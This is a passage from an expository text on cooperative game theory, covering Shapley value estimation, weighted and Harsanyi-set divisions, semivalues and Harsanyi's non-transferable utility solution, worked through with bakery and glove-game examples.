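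The simplest version rests on a theorem that Abraham Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. Among all payments that add up to v(N), the Shapley value minimises a weighted sum of the squared differences between each coalition's worth and the total paid to its members. With three players, all the weights are equal. In the bakery, the Shapley payments of 22, 10 and 4 differ from the worths of the six smaller coalitions by 10, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 8, and the squares add up to 204. An equal split gives 540. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, applies the same idea to a sample of coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) also fits dividends for pairs or larger groups, then divides each one equally among the group's members. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits decision trees and corrects for their errors.

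Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, samples coalitions together with their complements, uses decision trees to find the strongest interactions, and then fits only the odd part of the game. They compared it with other methods on eight games with 14 to 101 players, using roughly 100 worths per player. Its mean squared error was 9 to about 10,000 times smaller than that of ordering sampling. The smallest gains, 9-fold and 13-fold, were on the two games based on neural networks. The other six games were based on decision-tree models, which probably suit OddSHAP because it uses trees itself. But LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP that fits no interactions, also beat ordering sampling in all eight games.

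Fitting also takes computing time, so the best method depends on how long each worth takes to calculate. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions adaptively. It keeps a statistical model of the odd part of the game and repeatedly picks the coalition and complement that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley value. An earlier method of this kind could take hours or even days to choose its coalitions, and ShapleyOG reduces that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it beats methods with a fixed sampling plan when a single worth takes about a tenth of a second or longer to calculate, provided that a few thousand worths are enough. When worths are quicker to calculate, it may be better to sample more of them instead of selecting them carefully.

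Sampling orderings is still useful. *Adalina* (2026) proves that two versions of KernelSHAP need at most on the order of n log n worths for a given accuracy and confidence. Hoeffding's bound gives the same growth for orderings, though the two results measure error differently. Sampling orderings also keeps the payments of unrelated businesses separate. If the watch repairer joins the bakery, every ordering gives the repairer exactly 10 and the other three exactly 36 between them. Mayer and Wüthrich show that KernelSHAP lacks this property. In their example, its estimate of one player's payment was still about 5 per cent off after 100 samples, while a single ordering and its reverse gave that payment exactly.

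### A cheaper rule

Another option is a different rule that needs far fewer worths. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) propose one based only on what each player earns alone and what the whole group would lose if that player left. With n players it needs 2n + 2 worths, counting the empty coalition, so for 20 players it needs 42 instead of about a million.

The rule gives each player the average of those two amounts, then divides any surplus or shortfall equally. In the bakery, the averages are 21 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C. They add up to 33, and the remaining 3 is split equally, so each partner gets 1 more. The result is 22, 10 and 4, the same as the Shapley value.

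With three players this is unsurprising, because 2n + 2 is 8 and the rule uses the whole table. For larger groups, we can follow the dividends. A player's solo worth includes none of the dividends shared with others, while the loss when the player leaves includes all of them. The average therefore gives each member half of every shared dividend, which matches the Shapley value for a pair. For a group of three, the halves add up to one and a half times the dividend, and the equal correction takes the excess back from everyone, including players outside the group. Hiraki and colleagues prove that, as long as every player has a nonzero solo worth or a nonzero marginal contribution to the grand coalition, the rule differs from the Shapley value only through dividends of three or more players. The grand coalition's dividend cancels out because nobody is outside that group.

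Suppose that three engineers earn 12 if all of them work together and nothing otherwise, while a watch repairer separately earns 10. The Shapley value gives each engineer 4 and the repairer 10. A rule that takes less computation averages what each player adds when joining first and when joining last. These averages are 6 for each engineer and 10 for the repairer, which add up to 6 more than the group earned. The rule then subtracts 1.5 from each player, leaving each engineer with 4.5 and the repairer with 8.5. The engineers therefore receive 1.5 of the repairer's earnings, although they contributed nothing to them.

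Hiraki and colleagues protect null players by leaving anyone for whom both amounts are zero out of the correction. But a person can have two zeros and still contribute to a group. In the vote, any two of the three people can take the prize. Nobody wins anything alone, and if one person leaves, the other two can still win. Both amounts are therefore zero for everyone, so the rule excludes all three people from sharing the 12 and gives no answer.

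Hiraki and colleagues tested the rule on models that predict Californian house prices. It came close to the exact Shapley values and often did better than standard sampling methods. But only eight of the inputs were real, and the researchers filled the larger tests with random numbers. The results are encouraging for models in which a few inputs largely determine the prediction, but they are little evidence of how the rule performs for groups in which many players depend on one another.

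## Checking stability, unequal shares and lost information

Once the bakery partners have calculated payments of 22, 10 and 4, they can still ask whether any of them would do better by leaving, and whether they want to split every dividend equally. They may also want to know what information the seven worths contain that the three payments don't.

### Would anyone do better by leaving?

To test whether the Shapley value is in the core, the partners add up the payments in each coalition and compare the total with what that coalition could make without the others:

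| Coalition | Worth | Shapley payments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| A and C | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| B and C | 6 | 14 | 8 |

Nobody gains by leaving, but the margin is small for the two pairs that include A. If A and B could make more than 33 together and nothing else changed, their new Shapley payments would add up to less than they could make without C.

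The Shapley value fails this test in the glove game. Players 1 and 2 each own a right glove and player 3 owns a left glove. A pair of gloves sells for 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Players 1 and 3 have a dividend of 1, and so do players 2 and 3. All three together can still sell only one pair, so their dividend is 1 − 2 = −1. The Shapley value gives player 3

1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3,

and gives players 1 and 2 each 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

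Players 1 and 3 get 5/6 between them, although they could sell a pair for 1. If they dropped player 2 and split the extra 1/6 equally, each would gain 1/12. Player 2 would then have a reason to offer player 3 better terms, and the owners of the right gloves could go on undercutting each other until their gloves cost nothing. The core contains only this outcome, in which player 3 gets everything. Players 1 and 3 must together get at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 2, and the same argument for players 2 and 3 leaves nothing for player 1.

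The better forecast of the two depends on whether players 1 and 2 compete. If they agree to sell only as a team, player 3 faces a single seller, and an equal split between the two sides gives players 1 and 2 1/4 each. The Shapley payment of 1/6 lies between this 1/4 and the 0 they each get in a price war. The two answers move closer as the number of right gloves grows. If k people own right gloves, player 3 completes a pair unless he or she arrives first, so player 3's Shapley value is k/(k + 1). With nine right gloves, player 3 gets 0.9 and the others get about 0.01 each.

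Failing the test counts against a division only if some other division passes. When any two of three people can take a prize, the core is empty, meaning no division passes, so the partners would learn nothing about the Shapley value from its failure.

### When contributions grow with the group

A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. As Dehez recounts, Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a core, and that the core's corners are the divisions that give each player their marginal contribution in some order of arrival.

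In a convex game, these divisions are in the core because they give every coalition S at least v(S). Whatever order the players arrive in, each member of S joins the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. Convexity means the outsiders can't lower the newcomer's contribution, so the members of S together get at least what they would have got by arriving without outsiders, which is v(S). The Shapley value averages such divisions, so it also gives S at least v(S).

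The bakery game is not convex, so some arrival orders give divisions outside the core. If the partners arrive in the order A, B, C, they get 12, 18 and 6. A and C then have 18 between them, though they could make 24 without B. The order A, C, B also gives a division outside the core. The other four orders give divisions inside it, and the average of all six, which is the Shapley value, is also inside it.

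The Shapley value is also in the core of every game that meets a weaker condition, called average convexity. In such a game, the contributions of a coalition's members, each counted as the last to join, never add up to more than the same people's contributions to a larger coalition. In the bakery, A and B contribute 24 and 18 to their pair, and 30 and 12 to the full group. C's arrival lowers B's contribution by 6 but raises A's by 6, so the total stays at 42. The bakery meets the condition for every other coalition as well, so its Shapley value is in the core. The glove game fails the condition. Players 1 and 3 each contribute 1 to their pair, but player 1 contributes nothing to the full group, so their total falls from 2 to 1. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) extends the condition to players with unequal weights.

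### Giving players different weights

Shapley already considered dropping the symmetry axiom in 1953, in a doctoral thesis, for cases where the players differ in ways that the worths leave out. In a weighted Shapley value, each player i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the members of a coalition divide its dividend in proportion to their weights:

φᵢ(v) = Σ Δ(T) × wᵢ/w(T), summing over every coalition T that contains i.

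Here w(T) is the sum of the weights of the players in T. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling everyone's weight doesn't change the shares. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) gives an example with two dividends, one of 60 for players 1 and 2 and one of 30 for players 2 and 3. With equal weights, players 1, 2 and 3 receive 30, 45 and 15. If player 2 has twice the weight of each of the others, player 2 takes 40 of the first dividend and 20 of the second, and the payments become 20, 60 and 10.

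Shapley had bargaining ability in mind, but weights can also stand for the number of people behind a player. In the earlier example, a factory earns 100 a day if both its owner and a union of fifty workers agree. With a weight of 1 for the owner and 50 for the union, the union gets 98.04, which is 1.96 per worker, and the owner also gets 1.96. They would get the same if each worker had a separate veto, because all 51 people would then be interchangeable. Weighting by headcount may suit a dispute about fairness, but it is doubtful as a forecast, since a union that votes as a block has only one veto.

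Dehez uses weights for negligence in cases where several people harm the same victim one after another. Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, an ambulance crew makes the injury worse, and a surgeon makes it worse again. The three stages cost 6, 4 and 3, and no later stage would have happened without the earlier ones. The dividends are then 6 for the driver alone, 4 for the driver and the crew, and 3 for all three. If each dividend is split equally, the driver, crew and surgeon pay 9, 3 and 1. If a court finds the crew twice as negligent as each of the others and the dividends are split in that proportion, the three pay about 8.08, 4.17 and 0.75. Under either rule, nobody pays for damage that was complete before they acted.

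In 1987, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet extended the weights to include priorities. A coalition's dividend then goes entirely to its members with the highest priority, who split it by weight. If C ranks below A and B, who have equal weights, C gets only its solo worth of 0, while A gets 27 and B gets 9. C's share also approaches 0 if its weight shrinks toward zero while the others' weights stay fixed. When several weights shrink at once, the limit depends on how fast each one shrinks, so the players have to state their priorities separately.

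Someone still has to supply the weights. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (2026) examines when an observer could infer them from a person's choices. Suppose a project needs three people and returns 12. The evaluator compares each position with a lottery that may pay the whole 12 to the holder of that position, and is indifferent when the chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In a project that needs only the first two people, the chances should then be 3/5 and 2/5, because R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom requires their ratio to stay at 3 to 2. If the evaluator's answers violate the axiom, no weights or priorities can represent them.

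### How a higher weight can lower a payment

If weights measure bargaining ability, a higher weight should never hurt. Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that it can. In the glove game, let player 1 have weight w and the other two have weight 1. Player 1 then gets

w/(1 + w) − w/(2 + w) = w/((1 + w)(2 + w)).

| Player 1's weight | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
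| 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| 19 | 0.045 | 0.452 | 0.502 |

Raising player 1's weight from 1 to 4 cuts player 1's payment from 1/6 to 2/15, and doubles player 2's.

The reason is easier to see with orders of arrival. Dehez describes a lottery that produces the weighted values when the weights are whole numbers. Each player has as many tickets in a hat as his or her weight, and all the tickets are drawn one at a time. A player arrives when his or her last ticket is drawn, so players with more tickets tend to arrive later. Player 1's glove adds something only if player 1 arrives after player 3 and before player 2. With four tickets for player 1 and one for each of the others, player 2 arrives last with probability 1/6. Player 1 then arrives after player 3 with probability 4/5, so player 1's glove adds something with probability 2/15. A high weight makes player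 1 likely to arrive after player 3, but also likely to arrive after player 2 has sold a glove. Owen therefore proposed in *A Note on the Shapley Value* that the weights measure how slowly players reach a decision.

In *Value dividends, the Harsanyi set and extensions, and the proportional Harsanyi payoff*, Besner (2019) compares a weighted version of Myerson's balanced contributions with more general rules. The weighted version requires that the effects two players have on each other's payments be proportional to the weight of the player affected. A player with a larger weight therefore takes a larger share of both the gain from a useful partner and the loss from a rival. For example, when player 1 has weight 4 and player 2 has weight 1, player 2's presence lowers player 1's payment by 2/3, while player 1's presence lowers player 2's payment by 1/6.

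Dov Monderer, Samet and Shapley showed in 1992 that raising a player's weight never lowers that player's payment in a convex game, but does for some weights in every other game. The bakery game is not convex. If A has weight 1 and B has weight 3, C's payment rises to about 6.7 as C's weight approaches 6, then falls back toward 6 as the weight grows further.

*A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) proposed a remedy. Players still divide positive dividends in proportion to their weights, but negative dividends in proportion to the inverses of those weights, so a strong bargainer takes more of each gain and less of each loss. In the glove game with weights 4, 1 and 1, player 1 now gets 0.69, player 2 gets 0.06 and player 3 gets 0.26.

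A higher weight always helps a player under this rule, but the rule can give a player less than they would get alone. In Haeringer's example, nobody is worth anything alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 12 together, each of them is worth 6 with player 3, and all three are worth 12. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the payoffs are about −1.05, 7.13 and 5.92. Player 1 never lowers a coalition's worth and could get 0 by acting alone, so player 1 would leave. An ordinary weighted Shapley value can't give player 1 a negative payoff here, because it averages marginal contributions and none of player 1's is negative. Haeringer's rule is also additive only between games whose dividends have matching signs.

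### All the ways to share the dividends

A player has the same weight in every coalition. Besner points out that this can be unrealistic, since a person may have more influence over some partners than others. The partners could instead choose separate shares for each coalition's dividend. The Harsanyi set contains every division these shares can produce, provided no share is negative, the shares of each dividend add up to 1, and only members of the coalition receive any of its dividend.

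Several mathematicians found the set independently. Valery Vasil'ev studied it in Russian-language papers in 1975 and 1978. Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and Svata Sorensen described it in a Belgian operations research journal in 1977 and called it the selectope. Jean Derks, Hans Haller and Hans Peters, who had not heard of Vasil'ev's work, made it better known in 2000. Vasil'ev and Gerard van der Laan brought the earlier results together in 2002.

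Separate shares allow the agreement mentioned earlier, in which B and C bear the −6 between them and the payments are 24, 9 and 3. No single set of weights produces these shares, because A gets half of each pair's dividend but none of the three-way dividend. Yet weights of about 1.56 for A and 1 each for B and C lead to exactly the same payments, so the partners can't tell from the payments alone how the dividends were shared.

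This coincidence follows from a theorem. Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved that every division in the core is a weighted Shapley value for some weights, if we include the limits in which weights shrink to zero. The weighted values are in turn random-order values, and these belong to the Harsanyi set because the last member of a coalition to arrive takes its whole dividend. So

core ⊆ weighted Shapley values ⊆ random-order values ⊆ Harsanyi set,

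where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The ranges of individual payments show how the sets widen:

| Set of divisions | What A can get in the bakery | What player 1 can get in the glove game |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 18 to 30 | 0 |
| Weighted Shapley values | 12 to 30 | 0 to 1 |
| Random-order values | 12 to 30 | 0 to 1 |
| Harsanyi set | 6 to 36 | −1 to 1 |

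For superadditive games, the first three sets coincide exactly when the game is convex. All four coincide exactly when no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. The case of the injured cyclist meets this stricter condition, so a court could choose any shares for the three stages of damage without leaving the core. Dehez suggests that separate shares may describe a judgment better than weights do, because they let the court divide the cost of each stage independently.

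The theorem also limits what weights can justify, because for any division in the core that the strongest partner proposes, there are weights that produce it. Partners who want the weights to justify a division should agree on them, and on the reasons for them, before anyone calculates the payments.

The Harsanyi set includes divisions that some players would refuse. In the glove game, player 1 gets −1 by taking none of the dividend with player 3 and bearing the whole three-way loss. A natural restriction is that a player's share of a coalition's dividend may not rise as the coalition grows. Antoine Billot and Jacques-François Thisse claimed in 2005 that in convex games this restriction leaves exactly the core. Dehez shows that the claim is right for three players but wrong for four. If a coalition of s people is worth s − 1, the game is convex, but some shares that meet the restriction give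 the four players 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1. This division is outside the core because the first three players get 1.9 in total and could get 2 by leaving.

### Recent proposals for other shares

Some researchers who use the Shapley value to explain machine-learning models now recommend choosing the shares to suit the question. The players are a model's inputs, and nobody is bargaining. *Beyond Shapley Values* argues that the shares must add up to the total here, but the other axioms provide little justification. It proposes designing new rules from the random-order values and the Harsanyi set, perhaps with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities as efficiently as possible. As of 2025, nobody had tried this for dividend shares.

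*Beyond Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that adds up inputs 1 and 2 and ignores input 3, which is correlated with input 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value attributes 34 per cent of the variation in the output to input 1, 50 per cent to input 2 and 16 per cent to input 3. A rule with proportional shares, called proportional marginal effects, attributes half to each of the first two and nothing to the third. The proportional rule gives the better answer for someone asking which inputs the model uses, but the Shapley value might suit someone asking which measurements would help to predict the output, because input 3 contains information about input 1. The paper stresses that the choice of worths matters more than the choice of shares, and that no rule can correct badly chosen worths.

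Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, keeps efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and asks what remains possible without the null-player axiom. Every such rule divides part of each dividend equally among the coalition's members and the rest equally among all the players, outsiders included. The part that goes to everyone can depend only on the size of the coalition, so a rule for n players has n − 1 adjustable numbers. The grand coalition needs none because it has no outsiders. The bakery has two such numbers:

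| Part of solo dividends shared by all | Part of pair dividends shared by all | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first row is the Shapley value and the last is the equal split. In the second row, each person gets their solo worth plus an equal share of the gain from cooperation. This was the first rule the partners considered.

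The result also clarifies the experiments on how people divide money between others. De Clippel and Rozen needed only one number to describe their participants' choices because nobody in their three-player games was worth anything alone, so only the pairs mattered. D'Eon and Larson's characters had solo worths, so the second number is needed too. Even two numbers can't explain all of D'Eon and Larson's results, because their participants also violated additivity.

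Feys measures how close each rule comes to a fixed mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split. For four players, the solidarity value is almost the same as a mixture that gives the equal split a weight of about 67 per cent. When D joined the bakery and added nothing, the solidarity value gave the four partners 13.25, 9.42, 7.25 and 6.08, while the mixture gives them 13.26, 9.33, 7.36 and 6.05. Partners who like the solidarity value could therefore use the mixture instead, because it is easier to explain.

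### When the payoffs come in whole units

Equal shares also cause problems when the players must divide something indivisible, such as seats on a committee. Suppose there are three seats, two thirds of the voters approve of three right-wing parties, A, B and C, and the rest approve of two left-wing parties, D and E. The right-wing parties share a dividend of 2 and the left-wing parties share a dividend of 1, so the Shapley value is 2/3 of a seat for each party on the right and 1/2 for each on the left. Giving the seats to the parties with the largest fractions would leave a third of the voters unrepresented.

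Czarnecki and colleagues propose an indivisible Shapley value that avoids this. Each party first gets the whole-number part of its Shapley value, which here is zero. The remaining seats go one at a time to the party with the largest fractional part among those whose departure would cost the group at least one seat. After each seat, the worths change as they do in Davis and Maschler's consistency test, where a coalition may count the departing party as a member if the coalition gives up the seat that party received.

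Suppose A gets the first seat. B and C together now have a claim to one more, and so do D and E. If B gets the second seat, C has no claim left, because the right already has its two seats. The last seat goes to D or E. Someone has to break the ties between A, B and C and between D and E, so the rule can't satisfy symmetry. It can't satisfy additivity either. If D wins an election for a single seat, adding an identical election would give D both seats, even though D and E are equally popular.

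Every player ends up with the Shapley value rounded up or down. If the game is convex and all the worths are whole numbers, the result is also in the core. Without convexity, a stable whole-number division may not exist. Suppose that any two or three of four people can obtain one item, and all four together can obtain two. A stable division must give every pair at least one item in total, which is possible only if everyone gets half an item.

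### What the payments leave out

The Shapley value replaces a game's 2ⁿ − 1 worths with n payments. For 20 players, that is 20 numbers in place of 1,048,575. Many different games therefore have the same Shapley value. Three people who never work together and earn 22, 10 and 4 on their own would get the same payments as the bakery partners. If the first of them left, the others would lose nothing and the total would fall by 22, whereas the bakery's total falls by 30 if A leaves. An investor who wanted to insure the business against losing A would need the worths, because the loss of 30 can't be calculated from the payments.

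*What Semivalues Cannot See* studies how much information is missing even from a whole family of rules. A semivalue pays each player a weighted average of his or her marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are both semivalues. Now take four players with these dividends, and let all the others be zero:

Δ(ab) = Δ(cd) = 1, Δ(ac) = Δ(bd) = −1.

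Each player belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 and one with a dividend of −1, so the Shapley value gives everyone 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. But nobody is a null player. For example, player a adds 1 when joining {b} or {b, d} and subtracts 1 when joining {c} or {c, d}. These gains and losses cancel at each coalition size, so every semivalue gives player a 0, and the same is true of b, c and d.

No sensible business looks like this, because some of the pairs lose money. But the same pattern can hide inside one that does. Suppose that four consultants are worth 1 each alone, 4 in any pair, 9 in any group of three and 16 all together. Adding the four dividends changes only the pairs:

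| Pair | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 5 |
| c and d | 4 | 5 |
| a and c | 4 | 3 |
| b and d | 4 | 3 |
| a and d | 4 | 4 |
| b and c | 4 | 4 |

Both games are convex, so the Shapley value is in the core of each, and it gives everyone 4 in both. But the difference between the games matters to a manager who has to send out two teams of two. In the second game, the teams {a, b} and {c, d} together make 10, while {a, c} and {b, d} together make only 6. Calculating every semivalue for each consultant would give the manager no reason to prefer one arrangement over another.

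This can't happen with three players. Together, the semivalues give each player's total dividend from coalitions of each size, and with three players these totals determine every dividend. In the bakery, A's pair dividends add up to 24, B's to 12 and C's to 12, so the dividend of A and B is (24 + 12 − 12)/2 = 12. With four players there are six pairs but only four pair totals, too few to determine each pair's dividend. In general, the totals provide n² − n + 1 independent numbers, which is 13 of the 15 needed for four players and 91 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

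Unequal weights can reveal dividends that the semivalues miss. If player a has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the four hidden dividends give b −1/6 and c 1/6. *What Semivalues Cannot See* proves that all the weighted Shapley values together determine the whole game. Recovering the game this way would still require as many independent numbers as there are dividends, so reporting the dividends would be simpler.

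A shorter list may be enough, made up of interaction indices, which measure how much two or more players change each other's contributions. If a company calculates these for pairs at every coalition size, no group of five or fewer people can rearrange who works well with whom without changing the indices, but six people can. Including groups of three raises the limit from five to seven. These checks matter in markets that pay suppliers by their Shapley value, because a few suppliers could change which of them complement each other without changing any payment.

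It is harder to say how often the problem arises in practice. Of the 7,579 voting rules for five voters in which extra support never hurts, 2,524 share all their semivalues with at least one other rule. None of these is a weighted voting rule, which gives each voter a number of votes and sets a quota. *What Semivalues Cannot See* also measures what fraction of a game the semivalues can detect. For ten players, the fraction is 99.6 per cent in airport cost games and 8.9 per cent in random games. The contrast depends on the method, since the figures are 92 and 64 per cent when measured by dividends instead of worths. Few real groups resemble a random table of numbers, so the low figure shows what can happen more than what usually does.

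### When to report the dividends

Partners who only want to divide a sum of money need only the payments. The dividends are worth reporting too if anyone will use the results to choose teams, decide whom to replace or redesign the work, because these decisions depend on particular combinations of people. They also help when someone disputes a payment. C might object to getting 4 when the van adds 12 to A's bakery, and the partners could answer that C gets 6 from that dividend and loses 2 for the overlap with the shop.

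For a large group, the full list of dividends is too long to read, and errors in the worths can exceed the dividends of the larger coalitions. A report might reasonably give the solo and pair dividends, any dividends of larger coalitions that clearly exceed the likely error, and the sum of the rest, so that the figures still add up to v(N). If positive and negative dividends nearly cancel in someone's payment, the report should list them separately, because a payment of zero can go to someone who changes nothing or to someone who greatly helps one colleague and hinders another.

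## Harsanyi's 1963 solution when payoffs cannot be transferred

Every payment so far has relied on A being able to give B a dollar. This is often impossible. People may be dividing free weekends, credit for an invention or the choice of where to live, and the law or awkwardness may stop them from compensating each other in cash. A single number then can't describe what a coalition S can do, so game theorists use a set V(S), which contains every combination of payoffs that the members of S can bring about for themselves.

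In the 1950s, the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining needed no transfers but covered only two players, while Shapley's covered any number of players but needed transfers. Harsanyi wanted one theory that would agree with Nash's when there are two players and with Shapley's when payoffs can be transferred. He published a first version in 1959 and a simpler one in 1963.

### Two people and no money

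A and B own a boat and have 12 summer weekends to allocate. Neither may use it without the other's consent, and neither can pay the other. Each weekend adds 1 to A's utility or 0.5 to B's. If they allocate all 12 weekends, A's payoff x and B's payoff y satisfy x + 2y = 12. If they can't agree, nobody sails and both get zero.

Nash proposed in 1950 that the players choose the payoffs that maximise the product of their gains over disagreement. Here that means maximising xy, which gives A 6 and B 3, or six weekends each. A's payoff is larger only because of the scales we chose. If we doubled all of B's utilities, B would get 6 for the same six weekends.

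Nash derived this rule from four axioms. The outcome must be efficient, it must not depend on the utility scales, and it must treat players in symmetric positions alike. The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing options the players would not have chosen does not change the outcome. Suppose that A is free on only six weekends, which rules out every option that gives A more than 6. Nash's solution is still 6 and 3, although A now gets the most that A could get from the boat, while B gets half of B's maximum.

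Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defends the axiom with a true story. After a long discussion, a committee of economists chose one of three possible speakers. Aumann then remembered that one of the other two could not have come, and suggested reopening the discussion. The members laughed, including one who had recently attacked the axiom in public. The story doesn't settle the objection to the axiom, because the committee had already finished bargaining, and the objection is about what its members would have agreed on if they had known from the start that the speaker was unavailable.

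Nash's solution can also be found with weights. If we count B's utility double, A's gain of 6 equals B's weighted gain of 2 × 3, and no other allocation has a higher weighted total than 12. Such weights exist for any smooth frontier. At the point that maximises xy, an infinitesimal move along the frontier leaves the product unchanged, so y dx + x dy = 0. We choose weights λ_A and λ_B so that the same move also leaves the weighted total unchanged, so λ_A dx + λ_B dy = 0. Together, these equations give λ_A x = λ_B y. With these weights, Nash's solution both equalises the weighted gains and maximises their total.

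### Dividends without transfers

Harsanyi extended this idea to any number of players, using dividends that each player receives in his or her own utility:

1. Every coalition S promises each member i a dividend dᵢ(S), which may be negative.
2. If S forms, member i's payoff uᵢ(S) is the sum of the dividends from every coalition inside S that contains i. These payoffs must lie on the frontier of V(S), so that S can keep its promises and could not make all its members better off.
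3. Each player has a weight λᵢ, and the weighted dividends within a coalition are equal: λᵢdᵢ(S) = λⱼdⱼ(S) for any two members i and j.
4. The final payoffs uᵢ(N) must maximise the weighted total Σ λᵢxᵢ over everything the grand coalition can achieve.

The same weights apply in every coalition. Any two players belong to many of the same coalitions, and each can fall back on the dividends from coalitions that exclude the other. Harsanyi argued that if they bargain as Nash described, neither will accept a ratio of weights in one coalition that weakens his or her position in the others, so they settle on one ratio for all.

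In the bakery example, if B's utility counts double in every coalition's frontier, the right weights are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Coalition | Frontier | A's dividend | B's dividend | C's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x_A = 12 | 12 | | |
| B | 2x_B = 6 | | 3 | |
| C | x_C = 0 | | | 0 |
| A and B | x_A + 2x_B = 30 | 6 | 3 | |
| A and C | x_A + x_C = 24 | 6 | | 6 |
| B and C | 2x_B + x_C = 6 | | 0 | 0 |
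| A, B and C | x_A + 2x_B + x_C = 36 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | | 22 | 5 | 4 |

A's solo dividend is 12. B's is 3, which counts as 6 because B's weight is 2. Together they use 18 of the 30 weighted units that the pair can achieve. The remaining 12 are split equally, so each player gets 6 weighted units, which are worth 3 in B's own units. B ends with 6 instead of 12, but only the scale of B's payoffs has changed.

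A player with a larger weight λ receives fewer units of utility, because each unit counts for more. In a weighted Shapley value, by contrast, a player with a larger weight takes a larger share of each dividend.

When players can transfer payoffs one for one, only equal weights can satisfy step 4. If A's weight were larger than B's, moving a dollar from B to A would always raise the weighted total, so the total would have no maximum. With equal weights, step 3 splits every dividend equally, and the result is the Shapley value.

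### Finding the weights

In the examples so far, the frontier is straight, so its equation gives the weights. On a curved frontier, the weights and the outcome depend on each other.

Suppose that two players can reach any payoffs with y = 12 − x²/9, and get zero if they disagree. Start with equal weights. Equal gains then put both players at about 6.82. But at that point the first player would have to give up only 1 unit for the second to gain about 1.52, so equal weights don't maximise the weighted total there. We can give the first player a weight of 1.52 and try again:

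| First player's weight (the second player's is 1) | First player gets | Second player gets | Weight that fits this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.82 | 6.82 | 1.52 |
| 1.52 | 5.61 | 8.51 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 6.20 | 7.73 | 1.38 |
| 4/3 | 6 | 8 | 4/3 |

The numbers oscillate and converge to a weight of 4/3, where the payoffs are 6 and 8. This weight is called a fixed point because the calculation returns it unchanged. Hart describes the final payoffs as both egalitarian and utilitarian, since the same weights make the dividends equal and the total as large as possible. The bargaining problem determines how A's happiness compares with B's, so nobody has to decide this beforehand, and the comparison can differ from one problem to another.

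### Why an alternating sum measures what a coalition adds

Harsanyi also gave a formula that recovers the dividends from the payoffs:

dᵢ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) uᵢ(T), summing over every coalition T inside S that contains i.

This is the earlier dividend formula with player i's payoffs in place of the worths. It is easy to check, but it may be hard to see why adding and subtracting payoffs in this pattern measures what S promises to i.

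Grouping the terms in pairs helps. A gets 22 in the full group, 18 in a pair with either B or C, and 12 alone, so A's dividend from the full group is

22 − 18 − 18 + 12 = (22 − 18) − (18 − 12) = 4 − 6 = −2.

The first bracket is what B adds to A's payoff when C is present, and the second is what B adds when C is absent. B adds 4 with C and 6 without C, so the difference is −2. This difference arises only when all three players are present, so no smaller coalition could have promised it. With a fourth player, the sum would measure how much that player changes the −2, and so on for larger groups.

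The formula also shows what a coalition's members fall back on if they cannot agree. In the full group, A's fallback is the 24 that the smaller coalitions have already promised A, not the 12 that A could make alone. B's and C's fallbacks are 6 each. With B's counted double, these promises come to 42 weighted units, but the group can deliver only 36, so each player has to give back 2. Nash's product cannot be used here because the players are dividing a loss, but Harsanyi's third step still applies and makes the weighted losses equal.

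Myerson used the same grouping to remove the dividends from the theory altogether. The weighted dividends are equal in every coalition exactly when

λᵢ[uᵢ(S) − uᵢ(S without j)] = λⱼ[uⱼ(S) − uⱼ(S without i)]

for any two members i and j of any coalition S. This is Myerson's balanced contributions condition with weights added.

### Threats and what they cost

The frontiers above describe what each coalition can get if the outsiders leave it alone. But the outsiders may be able to hurt the coalition, and Harsanyi wanted the players' threats to affect the result. He took the idea from a 1953 paper by Nash, in which two players first announce what they will do if talks fail.

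In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) illustrate it with a game in which the players can make transfers. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The players can make 6 together if player 1 goes up. Let π₁ and π₂ be their payoffs if talks fail. They split the gain over this point equally, so player 1 ends up with

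π₁ + ½(6 − π₁ − π₂) = 3 + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between the two conflict payoffs matters. Player 1 wants it as high as possible and player 2 wants it as low as possible. By threatening to go down, player 1 makes the difference zero, and each player gets 3.

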